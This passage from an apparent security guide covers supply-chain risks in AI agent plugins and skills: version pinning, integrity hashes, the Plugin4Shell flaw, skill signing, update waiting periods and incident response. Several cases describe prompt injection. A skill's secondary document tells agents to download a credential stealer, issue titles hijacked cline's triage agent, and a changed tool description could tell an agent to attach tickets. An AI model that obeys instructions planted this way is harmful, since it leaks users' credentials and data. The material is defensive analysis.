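| Exact version with an integrity hash | Nobody, because a different archive fails the check | The same archive, byte for byte | Fixed only if a lock file lists each package with its own hash |
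| Full commit hash | Nobody, if the installer verifies what it fetched | The same source files, though a build from them may differ | Fixed only if the installer follows a lock file in that commit |

A pinned plugin's dependencies can still change, because a package usually specifies a range of versions for each one. If "tickets" lists a library as `^2.3.0`, npm accepts 2.3.0 or any later release before 3.0.0. A colleague who installs "tickets" 1.4.3 three months after the review may get a version of that library that the team has never seen.

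A lock file prevents this. npm writes one, `package-lock.json`, which lists every package it installed, including the dependencies of dependencies, with an exact version and usually an integrity hash. `npm ci` installs what the lock file lists and stops if that file doesn't match the project's manifest. This would suit the team if it ran "tickets" as a server in its own container, because it could keep the lock file with the container's other build files. The publisher's own `package-lock.json` doesn't help people who install the plugin, because npm ignores that file inside a published package. To pin the dependencies for everyone, the publisher has to include an `npm-shrinkwrap.json` file in the package.

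A commit hash identifies the source code in a repository, but people often run a package that may differ from it. In version 1.4.2, `report.js` was in the npm archive but not in the repository, so a pin to that release's commit would have identified different code from what the Gateway ran. Because the team installs from npm, it needs the hash of the archive that its reviewer read. `npm pack --json` prints this hash when it downloads the archive.

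Provenance records can connect a published archive to its source commit. Kapner describes Sigstore, which signs packages with short-lived certificates tied to an identity and records each signature in a public log. npm and PyPI both support provenance based on Sigstore. With such a record, the reviewer could see which commit and build process produced the archive without rebuilding it and comparing the files, but could not tell from the record whether the code in that commit is safe.

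### How OpenClaw installs a plugin from npm

The procedure below combines the lock-file check from OpenClaw's documentation of 4 May 2026 with the staging directory from its installation page of 25 October.

1. OpenClaw accepts a package name with an optional exact version or label. It refuses version ranges such as `^1.4.0`.
2. It looks the package up in the registry and converts a label such as `latest` into one exact version. If `latest` leads to a pre-release, OpenClaw stops until the operator asks for a pre-release explicitly.
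3. npm places that version and its dependencies in a private staging directory, without running their installation scripts.
4. OpenClaw compares the plugin's entry in the new `package-lock.json` with the version and integrity hash from step 2. If either differs, the installation fails.
5. OpenClaw runs the operator's install policy and checks that the operator has accepted the plugin's capabilities.
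6. It replaces the installed copy and records what it installed. If an earlier step fails, the previous copy stays in place.

Skipping installation scripts also helps with pinning, because a script could download further code that no hash in the lock file covers.

The comparison in step 4 catches cases where npm installs something other than what OpenClaw selected, for instance because a misconfigured mirror answered the second request. But both values come from the registry on the day of installation. OpenClaw doesn't have the hash that the team's reviewer saw, so on a first installation somebody has to compare that hash with the installed one.

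Alternatively, the team could keep the archive it reviewed and install from that. OpenClaw accepts a local archive with the prefix `npm-pack:` and applies the same lock-file check to it. Any dependencies that the archive doesn't include would still come from a registry.

According to the October documentation, each plugin now has its own npm project, whereas in May plugins could share one set of libraries. Installing one plugin should therefore no longer change a library that another uses. Each project also inherits OpenClaw's dependency overrides, which force particular versions of certain libraries, so reinstalling "tickets" 1.4.3 after an OpenClaw upgrade can produce a different set of libraries.

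When the team later runs an update, OpenClaw again checks which version the recorded reference points to. According to the May documentation, it skips the update if the installed plugin matches both that version and the archive's recorded identity. If the version is the same but the hash has changed, OpenClaw therefore does not treat the plugin as up to date.

If a package's name and version match the review record but its hash does not, the team should treat the mismatch as an alarm. npm does not let publishers replace a release, so the likely explanations are a different registry, an altered mirror or a damaged record. The team's install-policy script could detect this by checking hashes, as well as names and versions, against the review records.

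### What `--pin` covers

OpenClaw always installs one exact version, but it also records a reference to use for later updates. If someone installs `npm:tickets`, OpenClaw might install 1.4.3 and then move to 1.5.0 at the next update. With `--pin`, it records `tickets@1.4.3` instead.

The option works only for npm. The table shows what an operator can do for each source, as of 25 October.

| Source | How to pin it | What to watch for |
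| --- | --- | --- |
| npm | `--pin`, or an exact version in the command | Dependencies can change on reinstallation |
| ClawHub | An exact version, such as `clawhub:tickets@1.4.3` | OpenClaw also calls `@beta` a pinned selector, although the release behind that label can change |
| Git repository | A full commit hash after the `@` | A tag in the same place can move |
| Plugin marketplace | No option; OpenClaw records where the marketplace is | An update can bring in whatever the marketplace then contains |
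| Local directory added with `--link` | No option | OpenClaw uses the directory in place, so any edit changes the plugin |

OpenClaw's example of pinning a Git source uses the tag `v1.2.3`. A tag is easier to read than a commit but is a weaker pin, and the same syntax accepts either. OpenClaw also records the commit it resolved, so an operator can compare it with the commit the reviewer read. If the recorded reference is a tag, a later update resolves the tag again and may fetch different code.

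Pinning marketplace plugins requires a workaround. When OpenClaw installs from a remote marketplace, it accepts only plugins whose files are in the marketplace's own repository, so one commit pins all of them. Because OpenClaw also accepts a marketplace stored in a local folder, a team could download the repository, switch to the commit it reviewed, and install from that folder.

Operators can also lose a pin by accident. According to the May documentation, running `openclaw plugins update` with a package's bare name moves a pinned plugin back to the publisher's default release line. Naming a version in the command avoids this, and OpenClaw then records that version.

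Official plugins, which OpenClaw's own developers publish, have a further exception. By October, a later update could restore automatic tracking if the recorded version was no newer than OpenClaw itself. This applies to pins that an operator set by hand. If the support team pinned the WhatsApp plugin to avoid a faulty release, an update could install that release. The team can prevent this by specifying a version in the update command.

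### Unchecked downloads from ClawHub

An installer can have the right hash and fail to use it. OSV's *GHSA-3vvq-q2qc-7rmp* (2026), published on 9 April, describes such a flaw in OpenClaw, which could install plugins from ClawHub without enforcing the integrity data for the archive or its individual files. A researcher at Tencent's Zhuque Lab, which makes the A.I.G scanner, reported the problem.

The flaw, CVE-2026-42428, affects versions up to 2026.4.1, and version 2026.4.8 fixes it. It scores 7.1 (high) on CVSS version 3 and 6.9 (medium) on version 4. Exploiting it is difficult because an attacker has to alter the download at its source or on its way to the Gateway. But in the affected versions, pinning an exact ClawHub version gave operators little protection against a substituted archive.

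Upgrading OpenClaw presumably does not recheck plugins already on disk, so teams would be wise to reinstall anything they installed from ClawHub with an affected version.

By October, OpenClaw verified both the digest (hash) that ClawHub sends with a download and the digest of the archive itself. For older releases that have no digest for the whole archive, OpenClaw checks the path and SHA-256 hash of every extracted file and refuses the plugin if a file is missing, changed or extra. It also rejects ZIP archives in which two file names differ only in capitalisation, since on some systems one would overwrite the other.

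These checks show that the Gateway received the release as ClawHub published it. They do not protect against a malicious release, because ClawHub computes a valid digest for it too.

### Docker's commit pins

Docker, the container software company, publishes a catalogue of MCP servers and builds many of them from other people's source code. Since December 2025, Docker has required a full commit hash in the catalogue entry for every local server it builds. Its automated checks reject entries with a missing or malformed hash, so nobody can add one of these servers by pointing to a branch.

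Docker's main argument for the rule concerns audits. If a reviewer approves the code on a branch called `main`, the next commit makes that approval out of date without anybody noticing. Approval of a specific commit applies to the same files for as long as anyone uses that hash. Two people can also use the hash to check that they are discussing the same code. New information, such as a newly discovered vulnerability in a library, can still change the reviewer's opinion of those files.

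Pinned code goes stale, so Docker runs an automated job every night that looks for new commits. When the job finds one, it opens a separate proposal to move that server's pin forward, so a reviewer can see exactly which changes would come in.

Claude Code and Codex review each proposal. A critical finding blocks the change, high and medium findings produce a warning, and lower ones pass. Because the code under review may contain text written to mislead these agents, Docker runs them in containers with read-only access to the code, no direct internet access and no credentials. At the time of the announcement, the reviews had found logic errors with security implications, but nothing malicious. People still read the reports, but Docker planned to approve most updates automatically once it had tuned the criteria. That would weaken the review, since the agents' judgement would be the only check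 on many updates.

Docker also writes the commit hash into a label on each container image and signs the images. A user can read the label and check the signature to learn which commit Docker built the image from.

The rule fixes the source for each build but not the image a user downloads. If the support team ran a server from this catalogue under the image label `latest`, it would get whichever image Docker had published most recently, even if that image was built from a newer commit than the one the team had reviewed. To keep using the same image, the team would have to refer to it by its digest.

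### Plugin4Shell: pins that nobody checked

Marketplaces for coding agents also pin plugins to commits. In September 2026 the security company Air Security (AIR) disclosed that four widely used agents did not verify those pins. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* names Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. Each requested the pinned commit but did not check that it had received that commit. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could make the agent install different code while the agent still reported the pinned version.

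The fault was in the agent on the user's machine, so it could occur even if the marketplace and the reviewer had done their work properly. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, and they repeated the faulty step with each update. Substituted code could therefore reach people who had installed the plugin long before, without their doing anything, and it would run with their access to files and company systems.

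The fix is small. The agent has to check which commit it ended up with and stop if that differs from the pin (Constantin, 2026, *Plugin4Shell*).

AIR found the flaw in May, built working demonstrations against all four agents, and told the vendors in June. Their responses differed.

| Agent | Vendor's response | Status as of 27 September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Anthropic confirmed its fix on 17 June | Fixed in version 2.1.179 |
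| Codex | OpenAI added a check of the fetched commit, which AIR verified on 12 August | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | GitHub replied that its own hosting service blocks the technique | No fix reported |
| Gemini CLI | Google said on 4 August that it had deprecated the product and would not patch it | Permanently vulnerable |

The dates and the Copilot status come from Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), which compared AIR's account with the vendors' public pages. It found no entry in Copilot's changelog about verifying the commit. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, may have fixed the problem since. A missing entry is weak evidence, because Anthropic's release notes for 2.1.179 do not mention its fix. As of 18 September, no vendor had published an advisory and the flaw had no CVE number, so a scanner that relies on CVE records would not have flagged an old version.

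GitHub's reply is correct but incomplete. According to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, the researchers pointed out that Copilot also accepts plugins from repositories hosted elsewhere. GitHub's reference page for Copilot's command-line client recommends pinning to a commit for installations that are "immune to force-pushes or tag/branch moves". A Copilot version without the fix could not guarantee that protection for plugins on other hosts.

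Google advises Gemini CLI users to move to its newer agent, Antigravity. According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched*, Antigravity lacks the pinning system that this attack relies on. That removes the flaw, but users who relied on pins to stay on a reviewed version would need another way to do so.

OpenClaw fixed its unchecked ClawHub downloads five months before Plugin4Shell, so AIR's claim that Plugin4Shell is the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem is hard to accept. AIR also sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, and says in its report that neither was affected. The finding itself is well supported, since Anthropic confirmed a fix and OpenAI's changelog for version 0.146.0 describes the missing check.

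Kapner's article for Red Hat says that Claude Code plugin updates have no version pinning or content hash, so users get whatever is on the default branch. However, AIR's account and Anthropic's fix both imply that Claude Code did support commit pins. Kapner may be describing marketplace entries that have no pin, so administrators may also need to check whether an entry has one.

The company with 200 employees would have been exposed through Claude Code and Copilot. It can require a Claude Code version later than 2.1.179, and it can limit Copilot plugins to repositories hosted on GitHub until it has confirmed a fix. A stronger measure for both is to copy each reviewed plugin into the company's own marketplace repository. The attack requires control of the repository that holds the plugin's code, which an outside publisher would then not have. Somebody would have to copy in every update.

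### What a pin cannot fix

A verified pin keeps the reviewed code in place, including anything the reviewer missed. If "tickets" 1.4.3 contains a well-hidden backdoor, the pin makes every Gateway install the same backdoor. This is common, since most of the malicious components that Ox Security found were already malicious in the first version it saw. Pins help more when a safe component becomes malicious, as when a one-line change made the postmark-mcp package copy outgoing e-mails to an attacker.

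Pinning a plugin's version also preserves its accidental security flaws. The fixes for OpenClaw's Twitch and BlueBubbles plugins protected only those who installed them, so a team that had pinned the old versions would have stayed exposed until it updated the pin.

A pin also cannot control code that runs on someone else's machine, such as the e-mail server. Plugins that contain only the address of a server have the same weakness. Kapner notes that the operator can change what the server returns without a commit, a review or an automated test, so the team could pin every file in such a plugin and still get different behaviour the next day.

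### Hashing tool descriptions

The team can pin one part of a remote server, its description of its tools. When an agent connects, the server sends a list of each tool's name, description and accepted arguments.

To spare the team from comparing saved copies by hand, a runtime could hash each tool's entry at approval and check the hash at every connection. It would hide a changed tool from the model until somebody had read the new text. If the e-mail server's `send_mail` tool acquired a sentence telling the agent to attach recent tickets, the agent would not see it before a person did. MCP also allows a server to announce changes during a session, so the runtime would have to repeat the check then.

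Neither the hash nor a comparison by hand would reveal a change in what the vendor does with the messages. The server's answers also change with every call, so the team cannot pin them. A harmless wording correction would trigger the same alarm as an attack, and if this happens often, people will start approving changes without reading them.

The vendor could instead sign its descriptions. This would prove that the text came from the vendor, and the vendor could correct it without triggering an alarm. But a signature gives no protection if the vendor becomes malicious or an attacker obtains its signing key. For a server whose tools rarely change, comparing hashes is probably better.

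### Signing skills

Skills are easier to sign because they are files. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes that the operator's organisation sign each skill. A signed skill consists of its files, a manifest and a signature over both. The manifest lists the skill's signer, version number, classification label, permitted actions and verification level.

The runtime loads skills at startup, before it reads any outside input. It looks up the signer in a list of trusted keys, checks the signature, and confirms that the signer has the authority to grant the stated level. If any check fails, it does not load the skill. It also rejects an older signed version once it has seen a newer one, so an attacker cannot bring back a release with a known flaw.

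The agent cannot edit a loaded skill during a session without a recorded decision by whoever approves such actions, and an edited skill must be verified again before the next session. These rules would close the gap in Claude Code, where a user's approval of a skill carries over to later edits.

Metere's central point is that a signature shows only that somebody endorsed the files. It does not show that the skill behaves as its manifest claims. The scheme therefore has four verification levels:

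- **Unverified:** a person must approve every action that the runtime cannot undo, such as sending an e-mail or deleting a remote file.
- **Declared:** a trusted signer has read the skill and vouches that it stays within its listed actions. The runtime approves those actions automatically and sends any others for a decision.
- **Tested:** the skill has also passed tests with hostile inputs, and the runtime keeps checking it during each session.
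- **Formal:** a program has checked a mathematical proof that the skill stays within its listed actions. Metere describes this level as aspirational.

To pass the test, a skill's visible effects must match the log of approved and completed actions one to one. The skill fails if the log lists one e-mail but the mail system shows two, or if the log lists an e-mail that never went out.

The levels are meant to reduce the number of approval requests. Metere argues that people who have to approve everything soon approve without looking, so a runtime should ask only about what nobody has verified. That seems right, but this approach relies heavily on the "declared" level, where one reviewer's opinion removes most of the prompts. If the support team's reviewer had vouched for the skill bundled with "tickets" 1.4.2 and listed running commands among its actions, the runtime could have fetched the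 unreviewed helper program without asking anyone.

The proposal is at an early stage, and Metere sketches tests but reports no results. Metere also works at Enclawed, the company behind the reference implementation. The scheme assumes that nobody has stolen the operator's signing key. A list of approved hashes has no such key to steal, although an attacker who could edit the list could still add files to it.

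A list of hashes is enough for the support team, which has one Gateway and a handful of components. Signing is more useful for a company with many machines, because a reviewer can approve a new version once and every runtime will accept it without an administrator updating a list on each machine.

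## Managing updates, takeovers and removal

When a team approves a component, it judges particular files from a particular publisher, but both the files and the person who controls them can change later.

### How an approved component turns harmful

The simplest case is an author who ships a harmful update. postmark-mcp was an npm package that let agents send mail through Postmark, a commercial e-mail service. According to Koi, 15 versions worked as advertised. Then version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every outgoing e-mail to the developer's server. The agent couldn't detect this because the tool still reported each message as sent.

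The developer did not work for Postmark. Koi found that the package had the same name as Postmark's official GitHub repository and contained code from it, plus the extra line. Postmark says it had never published its server on npm. A reviewer who checked Postmark's documentation would have found no link to the package, and could have rejected it while it was still harmless. The publisher's profile would have been less help, since it showed a real name and many genuine projects.

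Koi guesses that 3,000 to 15,000 e-mails a day reached the attacker. It assumes a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, each at a different organisation sending 10 to 50 e-mails a day. The true figure was probably lower. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* gives about 1,643 downloads in total before the package left npm, little more than one week's downloads at Koi's rate.

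An attacker can also copy someone else's work exactly, gain users, and only then add malicious instructions. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes such a campaign against users of Paperclip, a popular AI tool. On 2 July 2026 the attacker cloned Paperclip's source code into a GitHub organisation with a nearly identical name. By 5 July exact copies of Paperclip's skills were on skills.sh, Vercel's public registry. On 11 July the attacker added a set-up document that told agents to fetch and run a program from the attacker's server. The program searched more than 100 locations for SSH keys, cloud logins, package-registry tokens and other credentials.

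Anyone who reviewed the skills before 11 July would have read harmless instructions. After that date, a hasty reviewer could still have missed the change, because the main skill files described ordinary tasks. The harmful command was in a secondary document that the agent opened only when it needed to install or start Paperclip.

By the start of August, the registry's counters for these skills had passed 1.7 million installs. Zenity Labs reached this total by adding up the counters of several skills that shared a repository and often referred to one another. Vercel counts installations, not people, so someone who installed six of the skills on two machines could have added 12 to the total. Zenity Labs does not know how many people the campaign affected.

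The same attacker also put two packages with a similar credential stealer on PyPI. Other researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the skills stayed on skills.sh for 22 days after they turned harmful. One campaign isn't enough to show which registry is safer, but the difference suggests that far more people were watching for malicious Python packages than for malicious skills.

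The original project may also lose control of its repository. Many skill marketplaces store only a link to GitHub. CraftedSignal's *Agent Skill Marketplace Supply Chain Attack via GitHub Account Hijacking* (2026) explains that when an owner renames a GitHub account, the old username can become available. Whoever claims it can recreate the repository at the address the marketplace still uses. CraftedSignal reports that 121 skills pointed to seven repositories open to this kind of takeover.

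AIR reports that 925 skills already in use were hijacked through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. This number is much larger than CraftedSignal's, which counts opportunities for takeover rather than completed takeovers. AIR's figure needs some caution because the company sells a plugin marketplace and its summary doesn't identify who took over the repositories.

Stolen publishing credentials have the same effect. On 17 February 2026 somebody used a stolen npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of cline, a coding agent. Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*, traces the loss of the token to an AI agent that cline's developers had set up to sort incoming GitHub issues and had given access to a shell. Anyone could open an issue with instructions for the agent in its title and, from there, reach the secrets used for releases.

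Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the problem on 1 January, but the project did not act until he published it on 9 February. The developers then tried to replace their credentials and deleted the wrong npm token. They thought they had finished because npm's management page showed no active tokens, but the old token still worked eight days later.

The unauthorised release differed from the previous one only in its version number and an added script that installed OpenClaw on the user's machine. OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) rates the severity low because OpenClaw is a legitimate program. That rating is fair for the harm done, but whoever held the token could have installed a credential stealer in the same way.

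### A waiting period before updates

A team that pins a plugin's version chooses when to update it. One common policy is to wait until a release has been public for a week, so that other people have time to find problems. If someone discovers that a release is bad T days after it is published, and the team waits d days to update, the team runs the bad release for T − d days, or not at all if T is smaller than d. The table applies this to a seven-day wait, assuming that the team updates as soon as the wait ends and removes the release on the day of discovery.

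| Release | Time until discovery or withdrawal | Exposure without a wait | Exposure with a seven-day wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cline 2.3.0 | About 8 hours | Up to 8 hours | None |
| postmark-mcp 1.0.16 | 9 days | 9 days | 2 days |
| Paperclip look-alike skills | 22 days | 22 days | 15 days |
| An invented release that nobody detects for six months | 183 days | 183 days | 176 days |

The date of discovery for postmark-mcp comes from Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025), which gives 26 September.

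The seven-day wait protects the team completely from the cline release but cuts exposure to the six-month release by only 4%. A 14-day wait would also have covered postmark-mcp, but the team would still have run the six-month release for 169 days. A longer wait therefore does little against well-hidden code, and the team needs other ways to find it.

The policy works partly because less careful people install first and suffer the consequences, but automated monitors also check new releases. Likhith (2026), of the security company StepSecurity, reports that its system flagged cline 2.3.0 14 minutes after publication. The release was still downloaded roughly 4,000 times before the maintainers deprecated it, so a short wait could have prevented plenty of harm.

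The same wait adds risk when the new release fixes a security flaw. Suppose an update to the WhatsApp plugin closes a hole that lets strangers past the sender allowlist. Attackers can learn where to look from the advisory that announces the fix. A team that waits a week to update leaves the hole open while most people are learning about it.

Whether to wait a week before installing a new release depends on the chance that the release is malicious and somebody will find out within the week, and the chance that somebody will exploit the old version during that week. If either event would give an outsider control of the agent, the damage is similar, and the team should wait only when the first chance is higher. For a release that adds features, the second is close to zero, so waiting is clearly better. For a release that fixes a published vulnerability in a plugin that strangers can message,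 the second is usually higher. Reading the changes before installing also lowers the first.

This leads to a rule with a separate path for urgent fixes:

1. Wait seven days by default, counting from publication, for new components as well as updates.
2. Treat an update as urgent if there is good evidence, from outside the release itself, of a flaw in the version the team runs, and if the flaw affects the team's setup.
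3. If the team can do without the component for a week, disable it and let the update wait.
4. Otherwise, review the changes that day, install the smallest release that contains the fix, and test it.

Evidence that an update is an urgent security fix has to come from outside the release, because whoever steals a publishing token also writes the release notes and can use that claim to make people hurry. A confirmation on the vendor's own site or a credible researcher's report should be enough. A CVE number isn't necessary, since Plugin4Shell, the flaw that let coding agents ignore their pins, still had none after the first vendors had fixed it.

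The second step also keeps the urgent path from becoming the default. Vulnerability scanners raise many alerts about functions that a plugin never calls, such as the spreadsheet reader that "tickets" depends on. Those fixes can wait as long as other updates do.

A waiting period needs a reliable start date. For an npm package, the team can count from the publication date that npm records for each version. The author of a Git commit can set its date, so for a skill from a repository the team should count from the day it first saw the commit. A remote server has no releases that the team can hold back, so a waiting period can't cover it.

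### A routine for approved components

The team can't monitor components it has forgotten. The Hacker News (2026) recommends first finding what is already running, because people installed most agent add-ons without review. A short table listing these components is enough for the support team.

| Component | Pinned to | Owner | Credentials within its reach | Expected connections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
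| "tickets" | npm version 1.4.3 and the hash of the reviewed archive | The engineer who reviewed it | Everything the Gateway holds | The ticket system |
| WhatsApp plugin, with its skills | An exact version | Whoever runs the Gateway | Everything the Gateway holds | WhatsApp |
| E-mail server | Its address and saved tool descriptions | Whoever manages the vendor contract | The e-mail token | The vendor |
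| WhatsApp account | One expected linked device | Whoever holds the phone | The chats on that number | None of its own |

The component's owner receives advisories about it, decides on updates and answers when somebody asks whether the team still needs it. If nobody will take that role, the team should remove the component.

OpenClaw can supply part of this list. `openclaw plugins list` has a `--json` option, so a script can save the output each week and show any plugin that was added, removed or changed version. The output doesn't include linked devices, and the team has to record remote servers separately. Teams can control plugin changes more strictly by installing OpenClaw through Nix, a system that builds software from a written configuration. According to OpenClaw, the install, update, uninstall, enable and disable commands don't work in Nix mode, so plugin changes have to go through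 the Nix source, where a colleague can review them.

The command `openclaw security audit` looks for settings that have drifted from safe ones. OpenClaw's *Security* describes a catalogue that gives each check's identifier, its severity and whether the command can fix the problem itself. Early in 2026 the developers added plugin checks that flag npm installations without an exact version, records without an integrity hash, and installed versions that no longer match their records. The command also warns about a plugin folder without an allowlist. Checks are added and removed between releases, so operators should consult the catalogue for their installed version.

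These findings concern the record-keeping around a plugin, so all of these checks could have passed if the team had installed postmark-mcp 1.0.16 with a pin and a hash. The audit is still worth running on a schedule, for example nightly and after each configuration change, with a message to the operator when the result changes. It is better for a person to decide when to run the automatic repairs, because an unexpected change may be evidence of an intrusion.

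When an owner wants to move a pin, the reviewer can focus on what changed between the two versions. npm's `npm diff` command prints the differences between two published packages without installing them. OpenClaw's `plugins update --dry-run` previews an update. According to OpenClaw's documentation from late November, operators should stop the Gateway before running the actual update.

Past cases suggest where to look. The bad cline release added an installation script, postmark-mcp added a recipient, and the Paperclip look-alike added a document outside the main skill files. A full comparison reveals all three changes, but comparing only `SKILL.md` would have missed the Paperclip one. New dependencies, newly declared tools and new web addresses also deserve an explanation from the publisher.

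A comparison, like a hash check, cannot detect harmful content outside the package. AIR demonstrated this with a skill for building landing pages. The skill instructed the agent to follow the set-up steps at a web address, which at first led to Google's genuine documentation. After people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's e-mail address. AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents. The Hacker News notes that nobody has independently confirmed this figure, though others have demonstrated the method.

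Alerts on a running system can catch some problems that reviews miss. The runtime, or a script beside it, can warn when the e-mail server's tool descriptions differ from the saved ones. A firewall can warn when the Gateway contacts an address that isn't in the inventory. A connection to the Paperclip attacker's server would have triggered that alert. The blind copies that postmark-mcp added probably wouldn't have, because they went through Postmark like every other e-mail. Only the mail log would have shown the extra recipient, so the team should also set an alert there for blind copies to outside addresses.

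### Removing a component

When a component is no longer needed, the owner uninstalls it, deletes its key at the service and removes its id from `plugins.allow` without leaving that list empty.

Removal after suspected malice takes longer. Suppose an advisory reports that "tickets" 1.5.0, which the support team installed last week, steals credentials. The team could proceed like this:

1. **Contain it.** Disable the plugin, then stop the Gateway. JavaScript code that the Gateway has already imported stays in memory until the process ends, and the plugin may have started other programs. If there is any sign that it did, disconnect the machine from the network.
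2. **Keep a copy.** Save the plugin's files, the installation record and the logs somewhere else. The developer of postmark-mcp deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, and a victim who had already removed the local copy would have had little left to examine.
3. **Uninstall it.** `openclaw plugins uninstall --dry-run` previews the removal. The `--keep-files` option leaves the code on disk, which is risky in a folder that OpenClaw searches for plugins. If OpenClaw loses its connection after accepting a request, it doesn't repeat the request, so the operator has to check that the plugin is gone.
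4. **Revoke every credential it could reach.** On this Gateway that means the ticket key, the model key and the e-mail token. Do this at each service, from another machine.
5. **Unlink devices.** Log out the Gateway's entry in the WhatsApp account and any entry the team doesn't recognise. An attacker's linked device keeps working after the plugin is gone, as lotusbail's did.
6. **Check the logs.** Look for unfamiliar addresses in network records, unexpected recipients in the mail log and unusual searches or exports in the ticket system. Also check for new plugins, skills, scheduled tasks and changes to OpenClaw's configuration.

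People tend to do the fourth step badly. Cline's developers deleted a token and checked a page that seemed to confirm the deletion. They now test whether the old credential still works. The support team can do the same by sending a harmless request with the old ticket key and checking that the ticket system refuses it.

Changing passwords may not be enough after a SmartLoader infection. Attackers hid this malware family in fake AI skills and MCP servers, and it installs a program that steals live login sessions as well as passwords. Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* (2026) reports that the security company Island advises isolating the machine and revoking browser sessions, OAuth grants, API tokens and cloud credentials.

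The response to a malicious plugin or skill depends on whether its harmful code ran. Zenity Labs recommends treating the agent and its host as compromised if the code ran, and investigating if it was only installed. If nobody can rule out that the code ran, it advises replacing the credentials. This distinction matters more for skills than for plugins, because a malicious skill may go unread for months, while an enabled plugin that steals data on import has already done so by the time anyone investigates.

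Uninstalling a component does not remove malware that has made itself permanent. In November 2026 AIR described TrojanPony, a campaign that spread a Windows trojan through fake "improved" skills. Infobae's *Alertan sobre plugins falsos de Claude Code que esconden troyanos* (2026) reports that the trojan creates four scheduled tasks to restart itself after a reboot. ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows* reports AIR's advice to reinstall the computer and change passwords and tokens from a clean device. That is a lot of work for one laptop, which is a strong reason to run the Gateway on a dedicated machine that the team can rebuild in an hour.

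Removing the e-mail server is different because none of its code is on the Gateway. The team deletes the server's entry from the configuration and revokes the OAuth grant in its vendor account. The team cannot recall messages the vendor has already handled.

### What remains after a registry takedown

When a registry removes a component, new users can no longer get it there, but the registry usually cannot delete the copies already on other people's machines. Koi warned that postmark-mcp would keep copying e-mails on every machine that still had it. Vercel and GitHub removed the malicious Paperclip skills within 12 hours of Zenity Labs' report, but people who had installed them still have to remove them by hand, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*.

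The cline maintainers deprecated version 2.3.0 instead of removing it, so npm warns anyone who installs that version. Updating to 2.4.0 replaced cline but left OpenClaw on the machine, so users had to uninstall OpenClaw separately. In general, removing a package does not remove other software it installed.

Copies also survive elsewhere. The original TrojanPony account was gone by late November, yet ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that AIR still counted 487 public repositories containing the malware. Of these, 413 were forks, and 20 were genuine projects that the attacker had altered with a stolen GitHub token. In the SmartLoader campaign, public AI registries carried more than 600 listings for malicious repositories, and some registries had copied the project's description along with its download link. A company's private mirror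 or an old container image can also preserve a removed component.

The support team therefore can't wait for a takedown notice. It can search its inventory for the name and version listed in an advisory, and the owner can then act the same day.

### Proposed duties for marketplaces

Registries could do more than delete listings. In *If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties*, Bouzoukas (2026), who works on platform governance, proposes that a marketplace should keep records that show what ran, what access it had at the time, what it changed, and when somebody stopped it. In one example, a finance team's new invoice add-on forwards a confidential attachment. If nobody can establish which add-on ran or what it sent, the parties to the dispute can only guess what happened.

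The essay asks marketplaces to verify publishers, disclose each extension's access in plain language, restrict risky actions by default, and give users a readable activity history. Marketplaces would also need an off switch that actually stops an extension, and fixed deadlines for removing abusive extensions and notifying the people affected. The essay proposes public reporting of the share of extensions with a verified publisher and clear disclosures, and of the typical time a marketplace takes to disable and remove an extension after finding it malicious.

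The Paperclip case supports the duty to notify. Vercel's counters recorded installations but not how many people made them, and a marketplace can't warn users it can't identify. Records of past versions would also let a user check whether the copy installed on 8 July was the harmless one.

The proposal is harder to apply to what happens after installation. ClawHub does not run the plugins it distributes, so it can record downloads but not what a plugin later reads or sends. Only the runtime could record that, and a native OpenClaw plugin has enough access to alter records on the same machine. Sending the records to the marketplace as they are created would protect them better, but it would also give the marketplace a log of what every customer's agents do, which many companies would reasonably refuse. It would be more workable for marketplaces to record publishers, versions, requested access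 and withdrawals, and for each operator to keep the activity log on a separate system.

A remote off switch has a similar problem, since whoever takes over the marketplace could use it to disable thousands of working agents. It would be safer for the runtime to check regularly for withdrawn versions, stop loading them, tell the operator why, and let the operator overrule a mistaken withdrawal.

The proposed response time also starts too late, because it leaves out the time before anyone reports the problem. Vercel and GitHub responded less than 12 hours after Zenity Labs told them about the Paperclip skills, but by then the skills had been harmful for 22 days. Marketplaces could help operators decide how long their own waiting period should be by also publishing the time between a bad version's release and its removal.
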